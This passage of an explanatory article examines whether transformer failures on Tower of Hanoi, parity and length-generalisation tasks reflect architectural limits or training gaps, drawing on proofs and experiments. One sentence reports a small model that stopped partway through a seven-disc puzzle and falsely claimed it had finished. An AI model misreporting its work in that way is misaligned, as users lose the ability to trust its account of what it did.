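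Another possibility is that occasional slips add up. Suppose a model gets each move right 99% of the time, regardless of the size of the puzzle:

| Discs | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% |

If a model makes errors at a constant rate per move in the Tower of Hanoi, each extra disc roughly squares its chance of solving the puzzle, because the number of moves roughly doubles. Its accuracy can then appear to collapse even though it is no worse at any single move. *The Illusion of Thinking* reports that DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disc puzzles and that its accuracy collapsed at nine. With a constant error rate, it would solve about 3% at nine, which is hard to tell from zero without many attempts. The Hanoi results for this model are therefore compatible with a small, steady error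 rate.

The Apple researchers answered a related objection by removing the randomness from R1's choice of tokens. R1 still collapsed, and in the Tower of Hanoi it did so slightly earlier, at eight discs. In Blocks World, which involves rearranging stacks of blocks, R1 failed at four blocks without randomness but didn't fail until thirty with it. Random choices therefore weren't the main cause of the collapse. But removing them doesn't prevent every slip, because a wrong move can also be the model's most probable choice.

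Shorter puzzles are better evidence for the Apple researchers' view. In River Crossing, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left together. Critics pointed out that the puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, so failure on those versions isn't evidence either way. But R1 also collapsed with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves. At the error rate that fits its result with eight discs, it should have solved this puzzle about 93% of the time.

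The *Comment* explains such differences by distinguishing the number of moves from the difficulty of choosing them. A simple rule gives each Hanoi move, while some other puzzles require a search through many possible moves. This is a good reason not to measure difficulty by solution length, but it also means that River Crossing failures may reflect weak planning rather than the length of the output.

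Even in the Tower of Hanoi, some models fail long before they run out of room to write the answer. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes Qwen3-4B, a small model answering without its reasoning mode, trying to solve the puzzle with seven discs. Its first 22 moves were correct, but at move 23 it tried to move the fifth-smallest disc, whereas the shortest solution moves the smallest disc on every odd-numbered move. It stopped at move 63 and falsely stated that all the discs had reached the last peg, although the shortest solution takes 127 moves.

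Few people could write out 1,023 moves without a mistake either, and we wouldn't conclude that they didn't understand the puzzle. We would show them the position where they went wrong and ask for the next move. We could test a language model the same way. If it chose correctly when shown only the current position, the long list of earlier moves probably caused the original mistake. If it still chose an illegal move, it would be hard to argue that it can apply the rule.

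## How can an architectural limit be told from a gap that training can close?

Even if a model makes illegal moves in the Tower of Hanoi because it can't apply the rules, we can't tell from those moves whether more training would help or whether no transformer of its size could learn the game. The clearest evidence on this kind of question comes from a much simpler task called parity, which is to decide whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. The answer for 10110 is yes, because it has three. Researchers have proved that some transformers can't compute parity, built others that can, and explained why training rarely produces the ones that can.

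### Four reasons for a failure

A network can fail at a task because:

1. no setting of its weights computes the right answers;
2. some setting does, but training doesn't reach it;
3. training would reach it with other data or another objective;
4. the trained network can already do the task, but the prompt doesn't bring this out.

A task is expressible if some setting of the weights computes it, and learnable if training arrives at such a setting. A failure is an architectural limit only when the task isn't expressible. Failures caused by missing data or poor prompts can be fixed. If a good setting exists but training repeatedly doesn't find it, the failure is harder to classify, because it depends on both the architecture and the training method, and a better method might remove it.

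### One bit in a hundred

Suppose a network must tell whether the number of ones in its input is even or odd, and an attention head gives equal weight to 100 bits, of which 50 are ones. The average is 0.50. Changing one zero to a one moves the average to 0.51 and changes the right answer from even to odd. Changing another zero moves the average to 0.52 and changes the answer back to even. The rest of the network would have to switch its answer every time the average moved by 0.01, or by 0.001 if there were 1,000 bits.

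Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved a general version of this. Changing one earlier symbol in a string of n symbols moves the representation at the last position by at most C/n, where C depends on the network's weights but not on n. On a long enough string, the network therefore gives nearly the same probabilities whether the number of ones is even or odd. A recurrent network avoids this problem because it can keep the current parity in its state and flip it whenever it reads a one.

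Hahn got a stronger result for hard attention, a simplified version in which each head uses only the position with the highest score. He showed that a small share of the bits can be set so that they receive the highest scores, leaving the output dependent on only a limited number of the remaining bits, however long the string is. Flipping any other unfixed bit changes the right answer but not the output, so no hard-attention transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute parity at every length.

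Both results concern strings of unlimited length. Hahn notes that for any maximum length, some transformer is always right, although it needs more layers, more heads or larger weights as the maximum grows. His result for ordinary attention also limits confidence rather than accuracy. A network that always assigns 50.1% probability to the right answer barely beats chance on the usual training loss, but its more probable answer is always right.

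### A transformer that computes parity

Chiang and Cholak (2022) used this difference in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*. They set the weights of a two-layer transformer by hand, and it got every answer right in tests on strings of up to 1,000 bits.

Their network turns a count into a position. Take the string 1011, which has k = 3 ones, and put a start token in front of it at position 0. The first attention layer averages the bits, which gives k/n, where n is the number of tokens. The feedforward network at each position i then computes, apart from a factor of 1/n,

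max(0, k − i − 1) − 2 · max(0, k − i) + max(0, k − i + 1)

This equals 1 if i = k and 0 everywhere else, so here it marks position 3. In the second layer, one head favours odd positions and another favours even ones. The difference between them shows whether the marked position is odd. When n is even, the final score is

s = (−1)ᵏ⁺¹ · 2 tanh(c) / n²

where c sets how strongly the heads favour their positions. The score is positive if k is odd and negative if k is even. With n = 100 and c = 1, the right answer gets a probability of only 50.004%, much as Hahn's bound would lead us to expect. A step that rescales the numbers in each layer, called layer normalisation, can make the network confident, but only without the small constant that developers normally include in it for numerical stability.

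Chiang and Cholak then trained transformers with the same number of layers and heads, starting from random weights. None learned parity, even when they tried many other settings. When they slightly changed the weight used to compute k/n in the hand-built solution, the error rose and fell so rapidly that gradient descent would have had trouble returning to that solution, which may explain why training failed.

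Whether a transformer can express parity also depends on its design. In the two-layer design, the information about each position includes the length of the whole string, which is unavailable to most positions under a causal mask. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) removes this requirement and several other unrealistic ones with a four-layer design that uses ordinary attention and works with or without the mask. The paper also proves that no one-layer transformer computes parity at every length, so two layers is the minimum, and a one-layer network's failure is an architectural limit that training can't overcome.

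Even the four-layer design is far from practical, because it relies on exact numbers and on position values such as i¹⁰, which reaches 10³⁰ at position 1,000. A network that uses 16-bit numbers, which keep only two or three significant digits, presumably couldn't carry it out.

### Why training rarely finds a solution

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, use average sensitivity to explain the difficulty. This is the number of bits whose flip would change the answer, averaged over all strings of a given length. For 101-bit strings, the average sensitivity of parity is 101, because flipping any bit changes the answer. For reporting the first bit's value, it is 1. For determining whether most bits are ones (majority), it is about 8, because a bit matters only when the other 100 are evenly split, which happens about 8% of the time.

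Now take a network that answers +1 or −1 and change all its weights slightly, in a random direction. The sharpness of the solution is

sharpness = E[(output after the change − output before it)²]

Hahn and Rofin prove that, for a wide enough network and long enough strings, sharpness is at least about the average sensitivity divided by the string length n, however small the change in the weights. For parity this gives 1, the value we would get if the network lost all information about the string and always output 0. For majority, the bound shrinks towards zero as n grows. Weights that compute parity on long strings therefore have almost no nearby weights that also compute it, so gradient descent gets little guidance towards them.

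Their experiments fit this account. They trained a separate network for each string length from 4 to 30 bits and kept the runs that succeeded. The sharpness of the parity solutions rose steadily with length, while sharpness on the less sensitive tasks was far lower and barely rose. With 25 bits, the error on parity fell suddenly just as sharpness jumped. Some networks did learn parity, so the claim that transformers can't learn it is too strong for short strings of a fixed length.

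Another experiment trained transformers on random yes-or-no functions of ten bits, using only part of the 1,024 possible strings. The functions they learned were less sensitive than the true ones. When several functions fit the training data, transformers seem to learn those that depend less on individual bits.

The theorem doesn't prove that training must fail. It describes the region around a solution rather than the path training takes, it applies to very long strings, and Hahn and Rofin proved it for transformers without a causal mask.

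### Parity one bit at a time

Written steps remove most of the difficulty. If tᵢ is the parity of the first i bits and xᵢ is the next bit to read, the model only has to write

tᵢ = xᵢ ⊕ tᵢ₋₁

where ⊕ gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. For 1011, the steps are 1, 1, 0, 1. Each depends on two bits, whatever the length of the string, so its sensitivity doesn't grow. Hahn and Rofin trained a network to write these steps and found that sharpness stayed low even with about 300 bits.

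The steps also have to appear in training. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) analyses a one-layer transformer that learns the parity of k of the input bits. Any finite-precision gradient method needs many updates if it learns only from the final answers. A single update is enough if the training objective also rewards the intermediate parities and the network receives the correct earlier steps as it learns. The same task can therefore be out of reach or almost trivial, depending on the training data.

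### Which tasks generalise to longer inputs?

A network may score perfectly on strings of the lengths it was trained on but fail on longer ones, so a high test score can hide that it never learned a general method.

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, predict when this will happen with C-RASP, a small programming language that resembles what attention does easily. A C-RASP program can count the earlier positions that meet a condition, add or subtract counts, and compare them. It can compute majority by counting the ones and the zeros and checking which count is larger. But no operation tests whether a count is even, and Huang and colleagues prove that no combination of the operations computes parity. Programs can also use limited information about position, such as whether a position is odd. That is enough to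 check whether a string of only a's has an even length, but not whether a string of mixed a's and b's has an even number of a's.

They then imagine an ideal learner that picks one of the simplest transformers that are right on all strings up to length n/2. If the task has a C-RASP program, the chosen transformer will also be right on all strings up to length n, once n is large enough. The proof doesn't give how large n must be, and it assumes the learner sees every short string and fits them all perfectly. It also doesn't prove that the learner must fail on tasks without a C-RASP program.

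In practice, transformers do tend to fail on longer inputs when a task has no such program. Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150. Of 17 pattern-recognition tasks from an earlier benchmark, the networks generalised on the 13 that have a program and failed on the four that provably don't. The predictions also held on eight algorithmic tasks, including copying, where networks learned to copy longer strings if no symbol occurred twice, but not if symbols repeated. All of these tasks are in TC⁰, so the theorem about serial computation couldn't have separated the easy ones from the hard ones.

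Later work has mostly confirmed the pattern. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) reports the same division after training on up to 200 symbols and testing on up to 500. According to *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026), C-RASP has been highly predictive, though its guarantees still assume an idealised learner. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) describes a convenient way to predict failure. If a task contains a disguised version of parity or of "flip-flop", it has no C-RASP program either. Flip-flop asks a network to recall the most recent value written and ignore anything irrelevant that came after it.

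*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) makes the division less absolute by describing a gap that more data would close in theory, although nobody could collect enough of it. In its bounded parity task, a string must have an even number of a's and no more than 2k of them. A C-RASP program for the task exists for every k, but it gets longer as k grows, and the number of training examples that would guarantee success grows exponentially. That number is only an upper bound, so fewer examples might be enough, but trained networks failed at moderate values of k.

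### Which test to run first

Given a new failure, it makes sense to start with the cheapest test. The table lists six in rough order of cost.

| Test | What success supports | What failure supports |
|---|---|---|
| Change the prompt | The model already had the ability, unless the prompt supplied the method or the answer | Little, since another prompt might work |
| Allow written steps | The model can do the steps but not all of them in one forward pass | The model may choose bad steps or make slips |
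| Fine-tune briefly | The architecture can do the task on inputs like those tested | The ability isn't close to the surface, or the examples were poor |
| Change the data or objective | The original training was part of the cause | The new training may also be unsuitable |
| Change the architecture | The old design contributed to the failure under that training | Training may be the cause, or a feature that both designs share |
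| Look for an impossibility proof | No setting of the weights works under the proof's assumptions | Almost nothing |

One working network proves that a good setting of the weights exists, but failed training runs can't rule one out, however many there are. Chiang and Cholak had already built a small transformer that computes parity when their training runs failed to learn it. Without that construction, the failures would have looked like good evidence that a small transformer can't compute parity. Many failures under varied conditions should still make us doubt that ordinary training will succeed.

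A proof can show that a limit is architectural because it covers every setting of the weights at once. But proofs are rare, and some would be extremely difficult. Hahn points out that if someone proved accuracy limits for ordinary attention as strong as his limits for hard attention, the result would settle a major open problem in complexity theory.

We can also read too much into a success. A network that gets every ten-bit string right may have memorised all 1,024 answers. Testing it on longer strings is a good precaution, because a memorised table has no entries for them.

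When a change to the architecture fixes a failure, it is particularly easy to misread this as proof that the old architecture couldn't do the task. Chiang and Cholak trained transformers to say whether a string of bits starts with a one. After training on strings of 10 bits, the networks were hardly better than chance on strings of 1,000, because the attention weight on the first bit was diluted among all the others. Multiplying the attention scores by log n, where n is the length of the string, solved the problem completely. The old design was therefore part of the cause, but it could still do the task, since Chiang and Cholak had also built a working solution without the new factor.

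### Does fine-tuning teach an ability or bring it out?

Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Born a Transformer*, used fine-tuning to sort several failures of pretrained models into architectural limits and gaps that training can close. They gave Llama and Qwen models a string of up to 50 symbols and asked for the symbol just to the left or right of a given one. The models were consistently better at finding the symbol on the right. The theory behind C-RASP predicts no difference, so Veitsman and colleagues suspected that pretraining had caused it.

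Researchers fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights on strings of up to 100 symbols and tested it on strings of 101 to 200. The gap in accuracy between finding a symbol's left neighbour and finding its right neighbour largely disappeared. The network also became perfect at finding the neighbour of a repeated symbol's first occurrence, which pretrained models had done badly. But it still made mistakes on the tasks that have no C-RASP program, which were finding the neighbour of the last occurrence and copying strings that contain repeats.

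The pretrained models had copied repeated symbols almost perfectly in strings of up to 50. They did poorly only when Veitsman and colleagues had them copy meaningless filler text about 500 tokens long. If the text contains both "dolor sit" and "dolor amet", a model that has just written "dolor" has to identify which of the two it has reached. Nearly all the copying errors began at words like this.

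The conclusion that transformers keep the limits they were "born" with is broader than the evidence for it. Veitsman and colleagues fine-tuned only one fairly small model and left out runs that hadn't fitted the training data.

Fine-tuning a model to find the left-hand symbol seems to bring out an existing ability. Pretrained models already had a few attention heads that copy backwards. In related experiments on copying whole strings, fine-tuning strengthened these heads, and removing them from the fine-tuned model reduced its accuracy on backward copying to zero. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites other evidence from 2024 that fine-tuning mainly strengthens existing circuits. But Veitsman and colleagues call the backward ability "latent" in one place and write of teaching the model "its missing capacities" in another, and both descriptions fit a weak circuit that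 is useless until training strengthens it.

The amount of information in the training examples gives a more exact way to tell whether fine-tuning taught a model an ability or brought out one it already had. If a model succeeds after 20 yes-or-no examples, their answers gave it at most 20 bits. That is enough to select one of about a million procedures already in the network, but not to supply the spelling of 128,256 tokens. If the model needs a million examples, fine-tuning may well have taught it something, although inefficient training could also explain the number. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) formally defines the difference between teaching and bringing out in terms of description length.

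Someone who tests a model only by fine-tuning it could also miss an ability that the model has. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) describes a 2025 comparison in which models drew several kinds of inference more flexibly from material in the prompt than from fine-tuning on the same material. Fine-tuning worked better when the training data also included inferences that the model had made from prompts.

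### Classifying the four failures

Tokenization errors are mostly gaps that can be fixed, even without changing the tokenizer or having the model write out its steps, since some recent models already count letters in easy cases. Just adding commas to the numbers improved GPT-3.5's addition, so the prompt's formatting caused some of those errors. The main fix for glitch tokens is training on text that contains them. Better tokens alone may not be enough for very long sums, because Huang and colleagues prove that adding numbers of unlimited length falls outside the class of tasks for which they can guarantee generalisation.

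**The reversal curse** is a fixable gap caused by the data and the objective, because changing either reduces it in the same architecture. This conclusion applies to a transformer with a causal mask that has to recall a fact from its weights.

Positional bias in simple retrieval is also a gap that training can close, at least at the lengths tested so far, because some transformers with a causal mask retrieve items equally well from anywhere in a list. The failure becomes architectural if the text can grow without limit while numerical precision stays fixed, because some different texts eventually become indistinguishable to the model. Finding the last of several occurrences is an intermediate case, because a transformer can represent a solution, but the fine-tuned GPT-2 didn't learn one that worked reliably on longer strings.

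The limit on serial computation is architectural when a network must track five cups through arbitrarily many swaps in one forward pass, with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision. This conclusion assumes that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, which is unproved. Failures at six-step calculations are probably gaps in training instead, and brief fine-tuning on such problems would test this with little compute.

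### Where researchers disagree

Part of the disagreement is about what "architectural limit" means. Veitsman and colleagues describe the errors that survived fine-tuning as fundamental architectural limits, but they also state that transformers can express every task they tested. By the stricter definition, those errors are failures of learning. The label is understandable, since the same tasks cause trouble in small networks trained from scratch and in a pretrained one. But the evidence comes from transformers trained by gradient descent on short inputs, and a different position scheme or training method might change the result. Huang and colleagues leave open how far new position schemes could extend generalisation.

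Researchers also disagree about what is worth proving. Hahn and Rofin want theorists to focus less on what transformers can express in principle and more on which solutions training can reach, because the existing theory of expressiveness doesn't explain why parity is hard. Kozachinskiy and colleagues still regard expressiveness as a guide to designing networks and explaining failed training. Both approaches help explain the difficulty of parity. The one-layer proof shows that better training can't make one layer enough, and the results on sharpness explain why two layers usually aren't enough in practice.

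It is less clear how much this matters for the largest models. Veitsman and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on very long texts may seldom be given a longer input, and they leave open whether generalisation to longer inputs would matter for such a model. For copying long identifiers or DNA sequences, they advise having the model call an ordinary copy-and-paste program.
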